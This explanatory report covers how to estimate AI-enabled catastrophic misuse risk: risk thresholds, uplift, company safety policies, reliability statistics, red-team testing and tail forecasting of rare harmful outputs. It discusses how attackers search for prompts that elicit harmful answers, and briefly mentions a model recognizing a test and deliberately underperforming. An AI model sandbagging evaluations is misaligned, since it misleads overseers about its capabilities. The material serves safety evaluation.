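# Estimating How Much AI Raises the Risk of Catastrophic Misuse

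## What a quantitative risk threshold asks us to know

Catastrophic misuse of AI occurs when a person or group uses an AI model to cause harm on a very large scale, for example by making a biological weapon or launching a cyberattack on a country's power and water systems. Companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, have published policies for deciding when this danger calls for stronger safeguards or rules out a release. Most of these policies are based on what a model can do, but some researchers want them to be based on a quantitative risk threshold, a numerical limit on the probability or expected amount of harm. For example, a threshold might allow a developer to release a model only if it adds less than one in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack.

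*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses a similar figure as an illustration. In its example, a company decides to release a system even though this raises the risk of someone using it to acquire a biological weapon by 0.01%. The paper adds that companies did not appear to have clear limits on how much risk of this sort they would accept. Much of the information a company would need to apply such a limit is not about the model, including how many people would attempt an attack and how far they would get without AI.

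### Harmful answers, uplift and yearly risk

Safety tests often measure a model's harmful-answer rate, the share of dangerous requests to which it gives a harmful answer. Trials with human participants measure how much the model's help raises a person's chance of success. The limit in the opening question applies to a third quantity, the amount by which the model raises the probability of a catastrophe in a given year. People who discuss AI risk often switch between these quantities, and an invented example shows how much they can differ.

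Suppose that one group every two years makes a serious attempt at a mass-casualty attack, and that each attempt has a 2% chance of success without AI. The yearly probability of a successful attack is then about 1%. Model A refuses all but one in 100,000 dangerous requests, but a single harmful answer raises a group's chance of success from 2% to 12%. A group whose software sends the same request 300,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one such answer. Model A therefore adds 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.10, or nearly 5 percentage points, to the yearly probability.

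Model B answers half of all dangerous requests, but its answers only repeat information found in any good library. They raise the chance of success from 2% to 2.01%, so the added risk is 0.5 × 0.0001, or one in 20,000. Model B gives harmful answers 50,000 times as often as Model A but adds about a thousandth as much risk. Under a limit of one in 10,000, the developer could release Model B but not Model A.

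The result for Model A depends on assumptions that a real developer would have to examine: that each of the 300,000 answers is an independent draw, that the group can recognize the good answer among the refusals, and that nobody at the company notices so many requests. The number of attempts matters just as much. If one group tried every fifty years instead of every two, Model A would add about 0.2 percentage points instead of 5, even though the model and the help it gives each user would be the same.

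### Uplift and the choice of baseline

Uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve with an AI model over what the same person could achieve with a stated baseline, usually the internet alone. Absolute uplift is the difference between the chance of success with the model and the chance with the baseline, and relative uplift is the ratio of the two. A rise from 0.1% to 0.4% is a fourfold relative uplift but an absolute uplift of only 0.3 percentage points. A rise from 20% to 25% is a relative uplift of only 1.25, but its absolute uplift of 5 points produces many more successful attacks for the same number of attempts. Koessler and colleagues want thresholds in absolute terms for this reason. Their example is that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

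Baseline risk is the risk that would exist without the AI model in question. This definition leaves a choice open, because a world without one model may still contain others. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses attackers who make little or no use of AI as its baseline. A developer could also compare its new model with those its competitors already sell, which would usually make the difference much smaller. Koessler and colleagues don't prescribe a baseline, but they insist that whoever sets a threshold must choose one explicitly.

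The choice of baseline can decide whether a model passes the limit. Suppose various companies make ten releases in a row, and each adds 0.009 percentage points to the yearly probability of an attack compared with the best model already on sale. Every release passes a limit of 0.01 points, but compared with a world without AI, the tenth model adds 0.09 points, nine times the limit. Koessler and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, allows arguments based on comparisons with other developers but attaches conditions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to acknowledging significant risks in absolute terms even where its own contribution to the total is small. If such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's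 board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the risk report.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. If safeguards stopped nine in ten of the groups that would otherwise have got help from Model A, the model would add about 0.5 percentage points a year instead of 5, which is still far over the limit. An estimate of residual risk therefore needs everything the estimate without safeguards needed, plus a figure for how well the safeguards work against people trying to defeat them.

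### The basic equation

Murray and colleagues build their estimates on a formula that is common in risk management:

risk = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The result is expected harm per year, the sum over possible outcomes of each outcome's probability times its damage. If there are several kinds of attacker or routes to an attack, an analyst applies the formula to each and adds up the results. To find AI's contribution, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for common thresholds across companies, calculates expected harm with and without AI and takes the difference.

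AI can change any of the three factors. Take again one attempt every two years and a 2% chance of success, and suppose a successful attack kills 1,000 people. Expected harm without AI is 0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000, or 10 deaths a year. Now suppose a model triples the chance of success to 6% and encourages more people to try, so that attempts rise from 0.5 to 0.6 a year. Expected harm becomes 36 deaths a year, of which AI accounts for 26. An analyst who measured only the change in the chance of success would have put the increase at 20 deaths a year.

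The first two factors give the expected number of successful attacks per year. For rare events, this is almost the same as the probability of at least one. For example, if attacks occur independently at an average rate of 0.05 a year, the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.05), or 4.9%. A limit on expected harm therefore requires all three factors, but a limit on the probability of a mass-casualty attack requires only the first two, provided that it specifies how many deaths count as mass casualties.

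A limit on expected harm alone treats some risks as equal that many people would not regard as equally acceptable. For example, a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths and a one-in-ten yearly chance of 100 deaths both come to ten expected deaths a year. Koessler and colleagues found in their review that regulators of other industries more often set several limits, with a lower permitted probability for larger accidents.

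Multiplication also compounds errors. If an analyst knows each of the three factors only to within a factor of ten in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in the worst case. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the likely range falls to a factor of about 54 (ten to the power √3). An error of that size could still place the same model well below a limit or far above it.

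### What the companies' thresholds leave open

In their own policies, the companies mostly avoid these calculations by using capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. These thresholds don't require estimates of how many attackers there are or what they would do.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic puts no number on "significantly" and does not specify a baseline for comparison in this threshold. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of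 COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. For this threshold, Anthropic compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023 and suggests that the scarce experts number in the hundreds, but it still gives no probability.

Anthropic rewrote this higher threshold in May 2026 to better match the danger it was meant to capture. The old wording covered significant help to threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic had conceded in April that, taken at face value, many existing models already gave such help. Models could thus meet the literal wording of a threshold that had no number, while the company saw no corresponding rise in the danger.

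In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the High threshold applies to a model that can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. The framework defines the baseline as unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, but it doesn't specify how large a difference counts as "meaningful". OpenAI's wording covers only the creation of a threat, whereas Anthropic's also covers its use, so the two thresholds apply to different parts of the path to an attack. OpenAI's wording may soon change, because Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems it was building.

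Google DeepMind comes closest to stating its threshold in terms of risk. Its September 2025 framework sets a threshold at models that give actors with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". An analyst could calculate expected harm, but the threshold gives no figure for "severe", so a reader cannot tell whether ten expected deaths a year would cross it.

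Policies across the industry are similarly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. No company reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which means the maximum risk it will accept in terms of probability and severity. Stelling and Murray did this work at SaferAI, an organization that develops quantitative methods, and companies score higher on their criteria for using such methods. But the paper also found that words like "severe" and "acceptable" lack measurable conditions, and readers can easily confirm this from the policies themselves.

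Murray and colleagues also object that experience can hardly refute predictions that use words like "significant". If a risk model predicts that AI will multiply damages by ten and damages do not change, something was clearly wrong with the model, but the same evidence would not refute a prediction of a "significant" increase. However, Koessler and colleagues point out that a developer can test an AI model's capabilities with much less uncertainty than it can estimate the resulting risk.

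### Numerical limits in other fields

Aviation and nuclear power provide examples of complete numerical limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Murray and colleagues convert this into one catastrophic event per 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of operation by a single reactor. British nuclear limits instead apply to a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant. A risk above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, operators are expected to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

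Each of these limits applies to exposure that can be counted. Airlines log flight hours, and a fleet of 400 reactors that only just met the core-damage benchmark would have one such accident every 25 years on average, so a serious error in the estimates would show up within a working lifetime. A limit of one in 10,000 per year on the risk from one AI model cannot be checked this way, because there is no fleet to observe and most frontier models are replaced within a year or so. Estimating that risk also requires predicting how many people will try to misuse the model, which engineers do not have to do when they calculate the reliability of an aircraft part.

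SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, specifies how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but not the yearly probability above which the risk becomes unacceptable. As Anterola and colleagues summarize it, the law treats as catastrophic a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic does not use this definition in its policy and addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents. It reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that killed 60 people would meet the legal definition but would probably fall well short of Anthropic's.

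Risk thresholds differ between industries, so copying a number from one of them would not settle how much risk is acceptable for AI. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

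### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. A company should first decide how much risk it will accept. It should then model the paths from an AI system's abilities to actual harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit without added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on for day-to-day decisions.

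In the invented example above, the limit is one in 10,000 per year and there is one serious attempt every two years. The model may therefore raise a group's chance of success by at most 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.02 percentage points, roughly from 2% to 2.02%. The capability threshold should be set at the level of ability where the model starts to provide that much help. If attempts are ten times rarer, the permitted rise is ten times larger, at 0.2 points. The capability threshold is easier to test against than the risk threshold, but it is subject to every uncertainty in the numbers used to set it.

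Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in making the calculation anyway. A common unit, such as expected deaths, lets a company hold biological and cyber risks to the same standard, whereas thresholds based on ability alone may allow far more danger in one field than in the other. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. Considering likelihood can justify looser rules as well as stricter ones, since a model may have a dangerous ability that few malicious people can access or use.

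Koessler and colleagues' main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Past incidents provide little data, so analysts rely on risk models and expert judgment. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know their AI models and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on malicious actors and society's weak points. A company with a product to sell has a reason to prefer low estimates, and the wide uncertainty makes them easier to justify. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each judge one stage of an attack so that no single person controls the result.

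They conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A company that crosses one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. A company could also leave a capability threshold where it is when the estimated risk is too high, if it has good reason to distrust the estimate. That latitude is sensible while an estimate may be wrong by a factor of 50, but it also restores some of the discretion that a limit fixed in advance was supposed to remove.

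## Why testing alone cannot show that a failure is extremely rare

A developer can estimate a model's harmful-answer rate by sending it thousands of dangerous requests and counting the harmful answers. This works well when harmful answers are common, but the rates that matter for catastrophic misuse may be tiny. The invented Model A gave a harmful answer to one dangerous request in 100,000 and still added nearly 5 percentage points to the yearly risk. A few thousand tests of such a model would probably produce no harmful answers, and the developer would then have to decide what it can conclude from that result. Engineers who assess software for aircraft and nuclear plants have argued about the same problem for decades.

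### The rule of three

Suppose a model has the same probability p of failing each test, and the result of one test has no effect on the others. The probability of passing all n tests is then (1 − p)^n. If p is high, a clean record would take a lot of luck. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that luck has a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean tests, the exact limit is 2.95%, and the rule gives 3%. AdvBench, a public test set, contains 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses all of them, the upper limit is 0.57%, or about one harmful answer in 175 requests.

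The limit shrinks only as fast as the number of tests grows, so showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion clean tests. At one second per test, that would take one copy of a model 95 years, or a thousand copies five weeks. A large AI company could perhaps run that many tests. But at a failure rate of one in a billion, a service that handles a billion queries a day would still average one failure a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes the same calculation for a million queries a day and a failure rate of one in a million.

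Tests that find no harmful output also cannot show that the failure rate is above zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in this case the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval, the standard exact method for such counts, stays at zero. The results therefore cannot distinguish a perfect model from one that fails somewhat less often than the upper limit.

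Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a series of tests with no harmful answers should change someone's estimate of a model's harmful-answer rate. Someone who initially thinks rates of one in 100 and one in 200 are equally likely should, after 520 such tests, lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the probability falls only to 44%, and if they are one in 100,000 and one in 200,000, it falls only to 49.9%. Kaur concluded that current test suites are large enough for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

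### How much prior knowledge helps

The 95% in the rule of three is not the probability that the failure rate lies below the limit. To calculate that probability, an assessor must first state how plausible each possible failure rate was before the test. In Bayesian statistics, this starting distribution is the prior, and combining it with the test results gives an updated distribution.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did this for software that runs continuously. They began with an assessor who knows almost nothing and treats all failure rates as equally plausible. If the system has run for a time t₀ without failure, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failure is

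t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, a 9% chance of another 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of another million. An assessor who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion hours without failure, which takes about 114,000 years with one copy of the system running.

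Littlewood and Strigini admitted that this prior is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about the systems they build. They therefore asked what an assessor would need to believe before a test to conclude, after only 1,000 failure-free hours, that the system has an even chance of surviving another million. In one of their examples, the assessor must already believe the system has a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours. The test raises this to 50%, so the assessor had nearly all of the final confidence before the test began.

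Such a prior needs its own evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini reviewed the possible sources. One is the development method's track record. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, an assessor with no other knowledge should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh system still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short, even assuming it resembles the earlier ones. Mathematical proofs can show that a program matches its specification, but proofs can contain errors, and the specification may not match the real world. Engineers can trust a bridge under normal traffic if it held twice that load in a test, but software has no such margin because a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different output. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining several kinds of evidence would justify somewhat stronger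 claims, but not ones as strong as aircraft require.

An assessor may also be unable to defend a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, which grew out of this work, requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can justify. It gives the least favorable result among all the priors that fit those beliefs. One belief it can use is the "probability of perfection", which Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues define in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* as the probability that the software will never fail in a specific operating environment.

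Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system is perfect in this sense and assumes nothing about the other 10%. After n clean tests, the worst-case probability that the next use fails is about 0.04/n, compared with about 1/n for an assessor who knows nothing. Bringing this probability down to one in a billion therefore takes roughly 40 million clean tests instead of a billion, or about 4 million if the assessor is 99% sure. A strong prior helps even more with predictions about long periods, because a system that is perfect today will still be perfect after a billion more uses. Salako and Muhammad (2025) worked out worst-case probabilities of future failure-free operation for several kinds of prior belief.

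The remaining doubt can also dominate the result. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagined that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most one in 10 million per flight, while the other 10% turn out much worse, at one in 100. A passenger who knows nothing more about a new model faces a risk of up to

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

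or one in 1,000 per flight, which is 10,000 times the certified figure. Strigini suggested that developers support their main claim with a weaker backup claim. If they can show that even the bad models have an accident probability of at most one in 10,000, the passenger's risk falls to about one in 100,000. Safe operation then lowers it further.

### Life-critical software

Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), published in the same year as Littlewood and Strigini's paper. They considered systems that must have a probability of failure of at most 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ on a mission of one to ten hours. A system that just meets the strictest of these requirements, 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Even with 10,000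 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

But developers usually fix each bug as it appears, and reliability growth models use the falling failure rate to predict how reliable the program has become. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment with six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs early in testing and on less than 0.08% after several fixes. A flight-control program that processes ten inputs a second would need a failure rate below 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. According to the tested program's fitted trend, its developers would have reached this rate after removing 23 bugs, but the last of those bugs alone would have taken about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the predicted wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even these predictions hold only if the trend continues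 far beyond the data.

Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In a study of nine large IBM products that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the bugs each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) uses that study to show why counting bugs is misleading. Fixing a hundred of these rare bugs prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one bug that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. For the same reason, the number of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that an AI developer has fixed is a poor guide to how often the remaining ones will work.

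Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority answer. Suppose each of three versions gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system's failure probability is then about 10⁻⁸ per hour, close to the required range. But Butler and Finelli calculated that without assuming independence, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

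In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explained that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to cause another to fail, even if the programmers worked separately. Later analysis of the same experiment, cited in Daniels and Tudor's *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022), found that three versions voting together were five to nine times as reliable as one. Redundancy therefore helped, but much less than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would suggest.

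Testing cannot easily show that software versions fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failures. A tester who took this as proof of independence would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

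AI developers face this problem when they combine safeguards. If a model wrongly answers one dangerous request in 1,000, and a separate filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000, together they would let through one in a million only if their errors were independent. A request unusual enough to get past the model may well get past the filter too.

### Thirty years of safe flight

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their paper after 20 years and found its message still valid. Faster computers had let developers simulate very long tests, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the software that checked the answers could recognize a wrong one. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and a proposed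 new reactor needed 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini added that the lowest failure probability anyone can support depends on the system and the evidence available, and is not fixed at one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, as their paper was commonly read to say.

Daniels and Tudor replied that things had turned out better than the 1993 paper suggested. The aviation industry's software standard, DO-178B, dates from 1992 and requires careful development and checking, but does not assign a failure rate. After nearly 30 years, with about 27,000 commercial jets in service, Daniels and Tudor knew of no airliner lost in passenger service because software developed to this standard had failed to meet its requirements. For this kind of failure in airliners, Butler and Finelli were wrong to predict that, without a major change in methods, disasters were "almost certain to occur with increasing frequency".

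But most of this evidence came from aircraft in service, so the people who certified the first aircraft under DO-178B did not have it. It also took an enormous amount of flying to collect. The industrial standard IEC 61508 suggests three billion failure-free hours to support its most demanding reliability level with 95% confidence. At 3,000 hours per jet per year, today's whole fleet would need about 37 years to reach that total, even if many different programs were counted as one product. The record is good evidence that the industry's methods work, and it supports a better prior for the next similar aircraft than anyone could have justified in 1992.

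The record also leaves out accidents in which the software did what its requirements specified. Daniels and Tudor include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 in this group, because the requirements specified that the software should push the nose down after a sensor failed. That behavior would have passed tests based on the same requirements.

Daniels and Tudor think testing usually proves less than Littlewood and Strigini allowed, because the probability of failure is rarely the same on every run. For example, a program that mishandles leap years could start on March 1, 2016, run correctly for 35,040 hours and then fail on February 29, 2020. The two sides disagree mainly about whether good engineering practice can justify more confidence in a program than testing can.

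### Whether the assumptions fit language models

Researchers have begun to apply this theory to language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of priors instead of a single one and reports the range of results. In a test on simulated data for a model that succeeds on 58.6% of tasks, the central estimate ranged from 57.4% to 58.2% depending on the prior when there were 1,900 test results. With 19,000, the range shrank to about a tenth of a percentage point. The data could outweigh the prior because the model failed more than 40% of the tasks, but the prior matters much more when the data contain no failures.

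The method also depends on an operational profile, a list of the kinds of requests that users send and how often they send them. Zhao reports that in one of the same group's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who sends equal numbers of both kinds would see a success rate of 73%, while one who sends nine of the easier kind for each harder one would see 87%. Zhao also cites a study in which changing the format of requests, but not their meaning, shifted one older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Developers can estimate the profile for an ordinary service from its logs, but for catastrophic misuse they would need to know what a handful of future attackers will ask, so testers have to make up the requests. Such tests can reveal weaknesses, but their failure rate is not an estimate of the failure rate in use.

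Test results can depend on one another in more than one way. Testers often write many versions of the same request, and if the model treats them all alike, the extra versions add no information. If 2,000 tests consist of 200 requests in ten versions each, and the versions always succeed or fail together, the upper limit on the failure rate after no observed failures is 1.5% instead of 0.15%. Answers within a conversation are also related, because each depends on what came before. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore limit their method to tasks that each start in a new session, and exclude agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools and memory).

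The system under test also keeps changing. Users interact with a combination of a model, its instructions, filters and other software, any of which the company can change. Daniels and Tudor say that testers must start again after every change unless they can show that it doesn't affect the earlier results. If each version needs three billion tests, a company that adjusts its filters every week would never finish testing.

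A person or program must also recognize each failure. If a grader misses half of all harmful answers, the true upper limit on the failure rate after a clean record is twice the calculated one. If it always misses a certain kind of harmful answer, the test provides no evidence about that kind. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would also produce 300,000 false alarms in three billion tests, and people would have to check each one before they could call the record clean. People make mistakes too, and Zhao cites an experiment in which participants overlooked some wrong answers from language models, particularly on difficult questions.

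### People who search for failures

Attackers cause a deeper problem because they choose their requests to make the model fail. Suppose that only one of a billion possible requests produces a harmful answer, and always produces one. If ordinary users choose requests at random, the failure rate is one in a billion. But an attacker who finds that request, or reads about it online, gets a harmful answer every time. Zhao leaves attackers out of the reliability calculation because they adapt to defenses and need not follow any fixed pattern of use. Claims about security need separate tests by people who try to break the system, along with analysis of the worst case.

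Even in a small test set, an average can hide requests that a model almost always handles unsafely. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) sampled a model's answers repeatedly on JailbreakBench, a public test of harmful requests. It estimated a 90% probability that at least one request got a safe answer less than 2% of the time. An attacker who found such a request could use it again.

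Persistence matters as well as skill, because a serious attempt at misuse involves many tries at several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studied tests that start an AI agent at each stage of a dangerous task and record whether it passes that stage. Suppose a task has four stages, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of success per try, and the agent can make 100 tries in total. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of finishing is about one in 10 billion. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about four in a million, roughly 40,000 times higher.

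The same test results can therefore support very different conclusions. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues considered an agent that fails all ten tests at each of four stages, and asked how many tries it could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, the answer is at least 169 tries if each failure erases all progress, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures rely on an assumption that the tests do not check, namely that the agent never does better in real use than it did from the prepared starting points, whatever has happened earlier in the attempt.

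A developer can also have skilled attackers test its model, and their failure to break it may be much stronger evidence of safety than a clean run on a fixed list of requests. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a testing team can break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt by this team is as informative as about 4,400 clean tests from a list on which an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 requests and a safe model once in 2,000. But if the team could break 85% of safe models, even five failed attempts in a row would be weaker evidence than one by the first team. Nobody has measured these percentages for the attackers who matter most, and future attackers may know methods that the testers did not. Kaur adds that a model may recognize a test and deliberately underperform. If all its answers then follow from that one decision, further tests add little evidence.

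A developer could avoid estimating how often safeguards fail by showing that the model lacks the ability to help, however someone asks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines this "inability" argument for cyber misuse, using a method for judging how much confidence a structured safety argument deserves. Inability would play much the same role as perfection does in conservative Bayesian inference, because no amount of searching can bring out help that the model cannot give. Strigini's point about doubt still applies, because a developer who is 95% sure that its model lacks a dangerous ability has to say what would happen in the remaining 5%, where a limit of one in 10,000 leaves little room for error. The argument also becomes harder to make as models become more capable.

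## Estimating rare model outputs from the tail of test results

If a developer sends a model 1,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all, the developer can conclude from the rule of three only that the harmful-answer rate on such requests is probably below 0.3%. But language models generate text partly at random, so a request that gets a refusal on one attempt can get a harmful answer on another, and some requests may be much more likely to get one than others. If the developer measures this probability for each request, it can look for a pattern in the probabilities and extend that pattern to a much larger number of requests.

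### Probabilities instead of passes and failures

The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. Suppose a model refuses two requests in a pass-or-fail test, so both get the same result, but one has an elicitation probability of one in 20 and the other one in 20 billion. Someone who sends the first request 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, while the second request will practically never work.

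*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, measured how much a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. They sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five fairly small models whose weights anyone can download. When they took one answer per request, always using the most likely next word, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B matched Llama-3.1-8B at 1.6% on single answers, but was ten percentage points lower when sampled 10,000 times.

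Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the program that judged the answers can make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, then with 10,000 samples per request, 63% of requests would seem to have produced at least one harmful answer, even if the model never gave any.

### The Gumbel-tail method

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used elicitation probabilities to forecast how a model will behave when it receives far more queries than its developer can test. Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they tried to predict how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries.

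The method uses the top-1/n quantile, Q(n), which is the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. In a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest probability is a rough estimate of Q(100), and the highest is a rougher estimate of Q(1,000). The test has too few queries to estimate Q(100,000) directly, so a forecaster has to extrapolate.

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample and extrapolates beyond them. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Its central theorem says that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value in a big sample approaches one of three forms, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, in which the probability that the largest value is at most x is

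exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

where μ and β set the location and spread. For large x, the probability of exceeding x is then close to e^(−(x − μ)/β). The logarithm of that probability falls in a straight line as x rises, and a forecaster can extend a straight line.

Elicitation probabilities cannot follow such a line indefinitely, because they cannot exceed 1. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each probability p into an elicitation score:

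ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 10⁻⁸ has a score of −2.9, 10⁻⁴ has a score of −2.2, and one half has a score of 0.37. The score rises without limit as the probability approaches 1. The researchers chose this formula partly by analogy with model training, where the logarithm of a model's average error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. Sending more queries and keeping the worst one is also a kind of search, so its results might improve in a similar way. The analogy only makes a straight line plausible, and the justification for using one depends on how well its forecasts perform.

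The procedure has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each of the m test queries and convert it into a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores. Pair the highest with 1/m, the next with 2/m and so on, since these are the shares of test queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative.
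4. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score that one query in n should reach, which is −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert this score back into a probability, which is the forecast of Q(n).

Together, the last two steps give

−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Because a is negative, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the top quantile is 10⁻⁸ at 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ at 1,000. In base 10, −log Q(n) falls from 8 to 6, or by a quarter. It then falls to 4.5 at 10,000 queries and 3.375 at 100,000, where the probability is about one in 2,400. Subtracting two each time instead would give a probability of one in 100 at 100,000 queries, 1 at a million, and an impossible 100 at ten million.

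Jones and colleagues derive three forecasts from the fitted line. One is worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among n queries, which they forecast as Q(n). This forecast is a typical value, not an upper limit. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that the worst of n queries exceeds the true Q(n) about 63% of the time.

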